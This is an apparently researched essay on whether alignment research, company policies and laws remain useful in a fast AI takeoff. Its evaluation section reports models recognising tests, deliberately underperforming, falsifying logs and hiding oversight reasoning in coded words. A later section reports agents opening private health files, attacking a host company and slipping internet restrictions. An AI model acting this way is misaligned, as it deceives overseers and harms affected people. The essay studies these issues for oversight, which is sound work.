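Even if a technique stops working after a capability jump, what researchers learned while developing it may still be useful. How much they can learn about superintelligence from present AI became disputed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that humanity will get only one chance to align it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes how they compare alignment to other unforgiving kinds of engineering, such as building space probes, where faults often show up only after launch.

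### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

Collier thinks the claim that people get only one chance depends on the unstated assumption that present AI is too different from superintelligence to teach them anything about it. If the two were similar enough, researchers could make their mistakes on weaker systems and correct them in time. Continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would therefore give people more than one chance. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that progress will be radically discontinuous, and she finds that their book barely argues for this. She also finds the book inconsistent because it uses present AI as evidence that superintelligence is coming but treats research on present AI as useless.

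Max Harms (2025) replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Collier has misread the claim. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now leads. He guesses that Yudkowsky would call present work insufficient, not irrelevant. People can do a lot of useful work on a very hard problem and still be far from solving it, especially if they cannot learn from many of their most important failures.

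He compares the situation to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but a miss would kill everyone. On this view, continuous progress gives people practice on related and probably easier problems. An AI that tried to take over and failed would teach them something, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

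Collier replied in a comment on Harms's essay. An earlier version of her review had said Yudkowsky believed that any present work is irrelevant to what comes after "FOOM", a nickname for runaway self-improvement. She conceded that she had chosen the most extreme wording, that it was inaccurate, and that she should have distinguished more carefully between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity. She still maintains that the book's core premise requires a radical discontinuity between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it.

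Her reason is that the book claims certainty. She would accept that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high risk of killing everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that it will kill everyone. She writes that their case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but she cannot see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book does not establish certainty. By this point the two disagreed less about whether present work is relevant and more about how confident anyone can be that it will fall short.

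They also disagreed about whether the book's own story contains a discontinuity. An AI in the story called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight, gets around its restrictions and develops a form of thought that its overseers cannot read. Collier regards this as a discontinuity. One commenter replied that Sable has the same general abilities as earlier models and differs from them mainly in degree. Collier answered that if Sable only does more of what its predecessors did, studying them should help people contain it. Another commenter argued that earlier models in the story had similar ideas but could not carry them out, and that about three technical advances separate Sable from them, roughly as many as separate GPT-5 from GPT-4.

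A further comment shows how oversight could fail without a large change in the model. An overseer with no sense of humour might supervise an earnest model well, then misunderstand it once it learns sarcasm. What people learned from the earnest model would still be mostly true, but it would no longer be enough to control the model.

### Irrelevance, insufficiency and having one chance

The exchange involves three easily confused claims. Let *p*(*w*) be the chance that the first critical try succeeds after people have done *w* amount of work.

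- Irrelevance means that *p*(*w*) is the same however much work people do.
- Insufficiency means that *p*(*w*) is low for the amount of work they will actually have done.
- Having one chance means that nobody can try again after a failure, so the chance of survival is simply *p*(*w*).

Irrelevance by itself would mean that a little more work now adds nothing, but insufficiency would not. Suppose preparation raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%. That is insufficient by any ordinary standard, because failure is still 96% likely and there is no second chance. But it reduces the risk of extinction by two percentage points, as much as an improvement from 90% to 92% would. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that saves an expected 166 million lives. This is a very good reason to do the preparation, even though someone deciding whether to build superintelligence should find 4% almost as alarming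 as 2%.

Preparation is nearly worthless when people can fail hundreds of times and try again, but not when they have only one chance. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, 35 attempts give a 51% chance of success, and preparation that doubles *p* raises this to 76%. With 300 attempts the chance is 99.8%, so doubling *p* adds almost nothing.

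Insufficiency would make extra work worthless only if no achievable amount could be enough. In an exchange with MIRI, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of this if present work is merely insufficient. He counted work done with help from roughly human-level AI, and the extra time that people might gain by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. Anyone who concludes that only a worldwide halt would make a meaningful difference has to be confident that none of this noticeably improves the odds.

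Suppose nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and the amount is equally likely to be anything up to 50 times what people will have done by the critical try. The chance that they have done enough is then 2%, and doubling the work raises it to 4%. People could conclude that the extra work would add nothing only if they were sure that alignment needs more than twice what they would otherwise do.

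MIRI staff expect people and weaker AI to make almost no progress on alignment if companies race ahead, because they think alignment requires a new understanding of how intelligence works. That is a reason to expect low odds of success, but it doesn't show whether those odds are 2%, 4% or practically zero.

Even insufficient work could be useful later. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares think a more knowledgeable civilisation could and should build an aligned superintelligence one day. If governments halted development, relevant work done now would contribute to that attempt.

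The third step of the pessimistic argument is that present work cannot help in no-window worlds. This requires that evidence from today's models be irrelevant, not merely insufficient, or that all such work be almost certain to fall short. Harms defends neither claim. But he says studying present systems is valuable only if it does not speed up AI progress or make people falsely confident. Preparation that doubled the chance of success would still do harm if it persuaded a company to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited for much better odds.

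### Whether gradual progress leads to a critical try

Some people who expect gradual progress deny that there will be a critical try. One commenter on Harms's essay expects AI systems to take over more and more of the world's work without any single system being decisive. He compares this to parents having genetically engineered children. The engineered people might become more capable with each generation and gradually come to hold most positions of power, but nobody would create "the superhuman" at any one moment. Developers could likewise release imperfect AI systems and fix their faults in later ones, as they did after Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, turned hostile towards a journalist.

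Another commenter replied that a try is critical if its failure would make people lose control, whichever system fails. To show that there will never be a critical try, a gradualist must argue that people could contain a failure at every step. Someone else pointed out that the point of no return may come long before any visible takeover. AI investment had supported little of the stock market's value five years earlier, but by 2025 it supported so much that people in the same discussion were using the cost of a crash as an argument against a ban. People could lose the ability to change course in this way without any single AI release causing it.

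Collier argues, more modestly, that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on what the AI's opponents can do. Developing a biological weapon, for example, might require many slow experiments however clever the designer is. She expects a wide range of AI systems that surpass human experts but could not defeat humanity alone, and what people do while such systems exist could change the odds of a takeover. Her view is compatible with an eventual critical try, but people might be much better prepared for it than they are now.

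In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the AIs people can safely study operate "under a different regime" from the first AI able to kill everyone. They compare relying on alignment methods tested on weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus accepts that the two kinds of AI would differ in an important way, but doesn't see why the change from one to the other should be sharp. Without a sharp threshold, Kraus argues, each generation could keep helping people align the next. The spacecraft comparison also gives more support to calling evidence from today's models insufficient than to calling it irrelevant, since tests on Earth still find many of the faults that would destroy a spacecraft near Mars.

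Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives an answer that does not require a jump in ability. In his analogy, a ruler gives a general one new soldier a day and concludes that the general can never stage a coup. The army grows gradually, but it eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed. Until then, a disloyal general who understands the odds has good reason to behave like a loyal one, so years of good conduct are weak evidence about what the general will do when a coup would succeed.

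The analogy assumes that the general already wants power and can judge the odds accurately. An AI that overestimated its chances would try to take over too early and fail. In a gradual takeoff with many AI systems that differ slightly in ability, some would probably make this mistake, and people would learn from it. Harms himself is unsure whether the first AI able to take over will also be the first to put much effort into scheming. The less AI systems scheme before they can win, the less people can learn from the period before the critical try.

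### Faults that disappear from view

Early failures are useful only if people recognise them. John Wentworth objected to Shlegeris that commercial pressure removes only the problems customers can see. A product sells equally well whether a fault is fixed or only hidden, so he expects the systems that look most successful to be those whose training rewarded hidden problems over visible ones.

Wentworth used Shlegeris's own example, Facebook's news feed, to show how the remaining faults might become harder to see. If optimizing the feed for clicks annoys people, they complain and the company changes its measure of success. An echo chamber lasts longer because each person likes what they see, though people can still notice the effect on others. The faults that last longest are those nobody notices or thinks to blame on the feed. Fixing a visible fault can create a hidden one. Wentworth thought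 Facebook might draw most people into one large echo chamber by promoting official accounts to counter misinformation, and a mistake shared by everyone in it would be much harder to see.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has 100 faults and users can see 80 of them. Developers appear to fix 72 of those, but 18 are only hidden. Users now see eight faults, 90% fewer than before, while the model still has 46, 54% fewer than before. The developers have made real progress, but anyone who judged it by users' complaints would greatly overestimate it.

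Real fixes can also teach people very little. Another reader of Shlegeris's post imagined a self-driving car whose developers got it to behave well by adding 1,001 patches, including a slight preference for looking at street signs. Few of the patches would apply to a different kind of AI, and patching until the product works would not help with a system whose first failure could do irreversible damage.

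Wentworth's argument is about which faults companies have an incentive to fix, and researchers who look for faults may still find ones that customers miss. Slow progress would give them more time, but that helps only if someone employs these researchers and gives them access to the models.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave differently in use. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, and OpenAI found signs of this in 2025 while examining the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a stage, before any safety training, that rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that stage, although the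 training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

The figure covers only what o3 put into words during one part of its training, so it is not a rate for AI in general. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent training runs also produced more "metagaming", their broader term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. Such reasoning does not always lead to good behaviour. In one test, where the model could give a safety board different answers from those it had submitted privately, it reasoned increasingly about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start.

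In the newer *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked to. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each of twelve models, they chose up to five questions that best brought out this ability, such as whether an interaction served a real need or existed to assess the model. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5.

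The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

A high score shows that a model can recognise tests, but not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. The score may also partly reflect writing style. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared, whichever company made them, tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. A model could also conceal its ability by answering dishonestly, which they did not test.

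A simple case shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from a good result. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one passes only when it recognises the test. If a misaligned model recognises each test with probability *q*, the chance that a model is misaligned after passing *n* independent tests is *q*^*n* / (1 + *q*^*n*).

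| Chance of recognising each test (*q*) | Chance of misalignment after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 47% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Passing the tests is irrelevant as evidence only if the model is certain to recognise them. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, one pass shows very little, but ten still help. The last column is too optimistic for real tests, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it. The scores from *EvalDetectBench* are not values of *q*, so they cannot go into this formula. A bad result is harder to dismiss, but Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave because it has realised that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

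### What current models have already revealed

These findings limit what people can learn from tests, but they also came from studying present AI. Researchers had long worried that a capable system would adjust its behaviour to suit its overseers. They can now study an early form of this in models too weak to take over the world and find out when it appears.

One experiment by Schoen and Nitishinskaya shows how much a controlled comparison can add. They told the model that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would prevent release. During the task-focused training, reasoning about the test increased a lot in the first version, where the model might have a reason to do badly on purpose, but not in the second. Both versions told the model it was being tested, so the difference between them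 came from the incentive.

The same experiment raised a concern about safety training. Between the end of the task-focused training and the released version of o3, the share of samples in which the model deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Before any model could do serious harm with such behaviour, developers could see that later training had not removed it.

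Another test gave a more encouraging but less certain result. The researchers strongly pushed the model to pursue a goal and gave it readings above a permitted limit to see whether it would falsify the log. It misbehaved in 95.2% of samples before safety training and 0.7% afterwards. Metagaming also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Wentworth's argument concerns this ambiguity, which the people who trained and studied the model are openly trying to resolve.

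Researchers can study a model's internals as well as its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite several studies that changed a model's safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising tests. Suppressing such a pattern can show how a model acts when it is less aware of being tested. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers usually lack for the leading closed models. A new kind of system might also represent the same awareness differently.

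Written reasoning may not stay readable for long. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the task, and researchers found this only through extensive manual reading. Training a model not to express such thoughts could teach it to hide them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore using models that still express them to check whether other detection methods work. If later models stop putting this reasoning into words, researchers will depend on the methods they have checked by then.

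## Whether laws, institutions and advance plans survive a fast takeoff

Evidence that a model is dangerous protects people only if somebody acts on it in time. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that a fast takeoff would make today's institutions useless along with today's techniques. Whether this is true depends mainly on when each measure has to work.

Incident response and the oversight of deployed systems take effect after a system misbehaves, when people investigate, shut it down, repair the damage and watch its successors more closely. Triggers have to work while progress is under way. A company or government tests new models, and strengthens its safeguards or halts development when one passes a stated threshold. Advance limits, such as caps on the computing power used in training, monitoring of AI chips, and agreements to slow down, apply before any dangerous system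 exists.

A jump in capability most directly undermines incident response, which assumes that people survive the incident and still control the system afterwards. If the first system after the jump can defeat human oversight, both assumptions may be false, even if the jump comes at the end of a slow takeoff. Speed alone does less harm to incident response, because when each system is only slightly more capable than the last, people can contain a failure with existing methods as long as they finish before the next system arrives.

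Speed is the main threat to triggers, because somebody has to run the tests, agree on what the results mean, make a decision and carry it out. Let *M* be the margin between the threshold and real danger, measured in progress at today's pace, and let *R* be the time people take to react. If progress is *s* times as fast as today, the trigger works only when

*R* < *M*/*s*.

If the margin is one year and the reaction time is three months, the trigger fails once progress is more than four times as fast. It can also fail if AI jumps from below the threshold to well above the danger level in one step, because *M* is then practically zero.

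Limits set in advance are much less vulnerable to a fast takeoff. A cap on computing power that is already in force does not require anyone to react, and inspectors can count chips without understanding the AI running on them. But if a new algorithm needed only a small fraction of the usual hardware, a developer could build a dangerous system without exceeding the cap.

A rule's default also matters, because reviewers may not reach a decision in time. If development may continue until someone proves it dangerous, a slow review gives the developer more time to go ahead. A rule that stops development until someone proves it safe avoids this problem, since the developer has to wait however long the review takes. A fast takeoff can get ahead of such a rule only if the developer breaks it, so a trigger written this way works much like an advance limit.

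### How quickly people reacted in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Incidents in 2026 allow a more exact measurement of how fast institutions move.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

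OpenAI reacted faster to a third incident. On 20 September an agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that users' images leaked as a result. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broad pause in training and evaluating its most capable models.

| Interval | Length | Share of a one-year takeoff | Share of a one-month takeoff | Share of a one-week takeoff |
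|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the chatbot; OpenAI announces a pause | 5 days | 1% | 17% | 71% |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins; OpenAI traces it | 9 days | 2% | 30% | takeoff already over |
| Agent opens Medicare files; Australian government is told | 84 days | 23% | takeoff already over | takeoff already over |

In a one-year takeoff, even the Australian government would have had about nine months left to act. In a one-month takeoff, only OpenAI would have known in time, and in a one-week takeoff, it would have had two days left after announcing its pause. At ten times today's pace of progress, AI systems would gain about 32 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index in 84 days, twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

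Three incidents are not a representative sample, and people might act faster if they thought a catastrophe was close. Better automated monitoring could shorten the time it takes to detect a problem, but the Medicare and Hugging Face figures cover only detection, not the response that followed. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, four weeks after it traced the attack. The five-day figure may also make the company look faster than it was, because the pause followed a series of incidents that began months earlier. If an AI successfully hides its misbehaviour, nobody will react to it.

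Ajeya Cotra would shorten these delays by having companies publish more. In her interview with Wiblin, she argues that small government agencies can't interpret the evidence fast enough or publicize the danger widely enough on their own. She wants companies to report their best internal test scores every three months, even for unreleased models. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since progress can become extremely fast only if people stop approving each step. Quarterly reports would be too infrequent to help during a one-month takeoff, but they could show beforehand that one was approaching.

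### What companies have promised

The best-known trigger was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic had to pause. In principle this was the safer kind of rule, under which development waits for safeguards.

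In practice the policy depended on tests at fixed intervals. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of changes that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That was sensible at the time, but a month-long takeoff could begin and end between two rounds of tests.

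Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and in April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Press reports in February said that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival. That condition would free it from having to pause in a close race, when a pause may be most needed.

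The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has largely replaced firm barriers with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Such arguments take time to make and check, and a fast takeoff would leave less of it. Anthropic already found them difficult in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold for AI research ability, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

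A later version defines the research threshold as the point where AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace take one year. This is a trigger at roughly *s* = 2. To apply it, people have to measure the pace over some period and work out how much of the increase is due to AI. Epoch's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, but most of that period came before AI led any noticeable share of Anthropic's research. If the pace kept rising quickly, it could be well beyond double by the time anyone had established that AI had doubled it.

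Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since it dropped the promise to do so. On 30 November, nine months after the change, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to shift technical staff to safety and security, and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Amodei describes the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

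Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. A fixed wait slows development by a larger proportion when progress is faster. If a new generation took 60 days to produce, the wait would lengthen the cycle by 23%. If AI could produce one in seven days, the wait would triple the cycle to 21 days.

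This makes the wait more robust to speed than a trigger, because it applies to every new model and nobody has to recognise an emergency first. However, it allows up to 26 generations a year and does not limit how much each one improves on the last. At that rate, gains of about half a point per generation on Epoch's index would keep progress at today's pace, while gains of 5.4 points would make it ten times as fast. The wait also binds only Anthropic, which can continue research with its older models during it.

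OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. Putting the burden of proof on companies suits a fast takeoff, since a company without proof would have to wait. But the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

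It would also be vulnerable to a jump in capability. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A new such technique could make a model far more capable while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

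OpenAI cites its September pause as evidence that it will make sacrifices for safety, and complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards. Webtekno notes that it was still unclear when the proposal was made whether the pause had ended. These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when its leaders want to. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival seemed about to overtake it.

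Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay before anyone outside learns of a problem. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September, OpenAI followed, and Anthropic has since started working with some. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Learning of a problem early helps only if the evaluators can stop the work or quickly reach someone who can.

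### A law with deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can calculate before a training run whether it will pass the computing limit, so whether the law applies does not depend on anyone noticing a dangerous ability in time.

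As enacted, the law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

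The deadline starts at discovery. If it had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 24 days after the attack began. It may not have applied, because the definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody does not clearly qualify. The law does not require the developer to stop training, even after a report.

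Amodei's outline for federal legislation goes further, with mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. If enacted, the speed limits would be the closest thing in American law to an advance limit on takeoff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate question from whether a particular model is safe to deploy.

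### Preparing what takes years to build

Cotra advises people to use the time before takeoff for work that AI will be bad at once takeoff begins. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, she expects AI systems to understand their situation far better than people do now, and to think and act faster. She therefore thinks people today can contribute most by starting things that take a long time however much intelligence is available.

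One example is physical infrastructure. AI could design a medical treatment or better protective equipment quickly, but somebody still has to build the factories. Another is public familiarity with an idea. Cotra thinks it takes years before leaders will readily consider a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development and direct much of AI's labour to safety. AI might work out the terms of such a treaty in days, but officials from both countries would still have to meet, agree to it and ratify it.

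Her third example is AI for governments. Many small rules make it harder for public agencies than for companies to adopt AI, and she worries that regulators will move much more slowly than the companies they regulate. An agency could speed up along with the companies if it already had secure systems, trained staff and permission to use AI, but if it only began the paperwork during takeoff, it would probably not finish until takeoff was over.

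Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that an aligned superintelligence might solve many problems, but that some of those problems will arrive before it does. It also argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AI reaches human level, are feasible only if people start work on them beforehand.

The history of Anthropic's policy gives a rough idea of how long a voluntary policy takes to become law. As thezvi acknowledges, it prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then made such frameworks a legal requirement. More than two years passed between the policy's first version and the start of SB 53, and the New York law takes effect only in January 2027. That is far too slow for a takeoff of a year or less. But the legal requirement to publish a framework has outlasted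 Anthropic's own promise to pause, so some early institutional work can survive even when the organisation that began it changes course.

Premise 2 therefore fails for much of this preparation. A jump in AI capability might make a tool for reading a model's internals obsolete, but not factories, legal powers or diplomatic contacts, because these don't depend on how an AI works inside. They could still be insufficient, or suited to a different emergency from the one that happens. As Chan and colleagues argued, a short takeoff makes it more important to have them ready.

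### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow takeoff. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each checks that the other is complying.

Kokotajlo explains in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the plan would hold AI research to a more ordinary pace and require companies to publish how they train their models. Advanced AI would spread to many companies and countries, so no small group would have a monopoly on it. Countries would also keep the ability to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal collapsed.

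The plan depends on finding the hardware. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Equipment to verify how countries use this computing power would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project with smuggled chips would still be possible, but the group thinks it could not keep up with projects run in the open.

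Under the plan, countries would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the best human experts. In the earlier formula *W* = *G*/*s*, this reduces *s* almost to zero while AI is inside the window for AI-assisted alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but he thinks it plausible that a billion honest, aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do so in a few years. If they did not, the pause could continue indefinitely. As Conitzer's objection implies, though, people would first have to make those AI researchers trustworthy.

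Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be too short, partly because misaligned systems might hide their faults. The basic design of AI may also change several times on the way to superintelligence, and developers may have to stop and retrain more than once. Safety measures can also slow training, and a developer going as fast as possible could not use those that do.

Even under this plan, change would be faster than in the past. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of being adopted, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it is. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

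### Objections to slowing down

Many people think a halt is politically infeasible. An article from CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to agree. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, but that they might struggle to agree.

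Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that the fear of authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would favour one that included everybody. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply to such a pause, but his belief that companies can build powerful AI safely assumes much of what is in dispute, that people can solve alignment at the speed companies intend to go.

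In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Clara Collier reports in her review of the book that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies could not be implemented and would ruin the world economy. Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that eight such chips cost over $200,000 and normally run in data centres, so monitoring would affect few people, and that existing AI products could stay in use. He accepts that if the next generation of AI would have been safe, the world would lose whatever it would have added.

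Supporters can pursue smaller steps before there is a treaty. Kokotajlo's list includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research, perhaps to 20%. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that creating the option to pause later is a worthwhile first step but not enough. That option would also help in a fast takeoff, because governments could impose a halt in days instead of having to design one first.

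A halt could also be badly implemented. Rules based only on hardware would still let researchers look for algorithms that need less of it. thezvi worries that companies could easily game required risk reports, and points out that Anthropic has written one framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually follows.

The most serious danger is that a deal breaks down. Chips would continue to accumulate during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo warns that a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If, as an illustration, this made progress three times as fast as it would have been without the deal, a window of 2.4 months would shrink to about 24 days. His remedy is to destroy the data centres built since the deal began. But countries would have to do this just as they stopped trusting each other, so it is credible only if each side can enforce it without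 the other's help.

Rivals might also use the time to catch up. A company with a six-month lead would lose about a quarter of it in a six-week pause if its rivals kept working. The loss would be smaller if the rivals depended on copying the leader. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies largely do, and that slowing American companies would therefore slow them too.

Plan A deliberately lets others catch up, because it treats a monopoly on superintelligence as a greater danger than having many competitors. Letting others catch up is much safer when everyone is under the same limits. Openness about training methods would speed up the laggards with or without a deal, so a country that required openness before the limits existed could bring more competitors into the race.

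## Whether fast takeoff raises or lowers the value of working now

Step 3 of the pessimistic argument, that present work cannot help in no-window worlds, is too strong, because factories, legal powers and diplomatic contacts can still be useful after a fast takeoff. Technical work may be much less useful then. Step 4, that people should aim present work at worlds with a window, therefore depends on whether the scarcity of other work in no-window worlds makes up for technical work being less useful there.

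### The case for preparing for a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for directing technical research at fast takeoffs because fewer people would work on AI safety before one. In a slow takeoff, they expect concern about AI to spread until society supports safety work at least as strongly as it supports work on climate change. Most of the people who ever work on the problem would join at that stage, but a fast takeoff would happen before they could.

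The economist Robin Hanson also ties the case for early work to a sudden takeoff, although he thinks one is unlikely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gives two general reasons to put off work on a distant problem. People will know more about it later, and the resources they save in the meantime will grow, so he thinks anyone who wants to act early has to show that the problem is an exception.

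Hanson accepts that "foom" would be a reason to work now. In this scenario, a small team's AI improves so fast that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Nobody could influence it after that, so people would have to do all their work beforehand and, since they can't predict the date, start now. If AI arrived all at once and the average wait were two centuries, it would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year, which Hanson considers high enough to act on. He expects progress to consist of many small steps, in which case the wait would be close to the average and there would be plenty of warning.

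Foom is narrower than fast takeoff, because many companies could advance together within a few months without any of them overpowering the rest. But the two overlap enough to pose a problem for step 4. Hanson thinks work on scenarios that give warning can mostly wait. If people also wrote off sudden takeoffs as hopeless, they would have almost no reason to work on AI safety now.

Hanson's case for waiting is weaker now in one respect. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he compared building a field of AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He said people should build a field just before they need it, and study concrete systems instead of abstract descriptions. Concrete systems now exist, so by his own standard this may be the right time to build the field.

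### Urgency without a sudden explosion

Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, disputes that the case for early work depends on fast takeoff. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in 2017, gives four other reasons to start soon.

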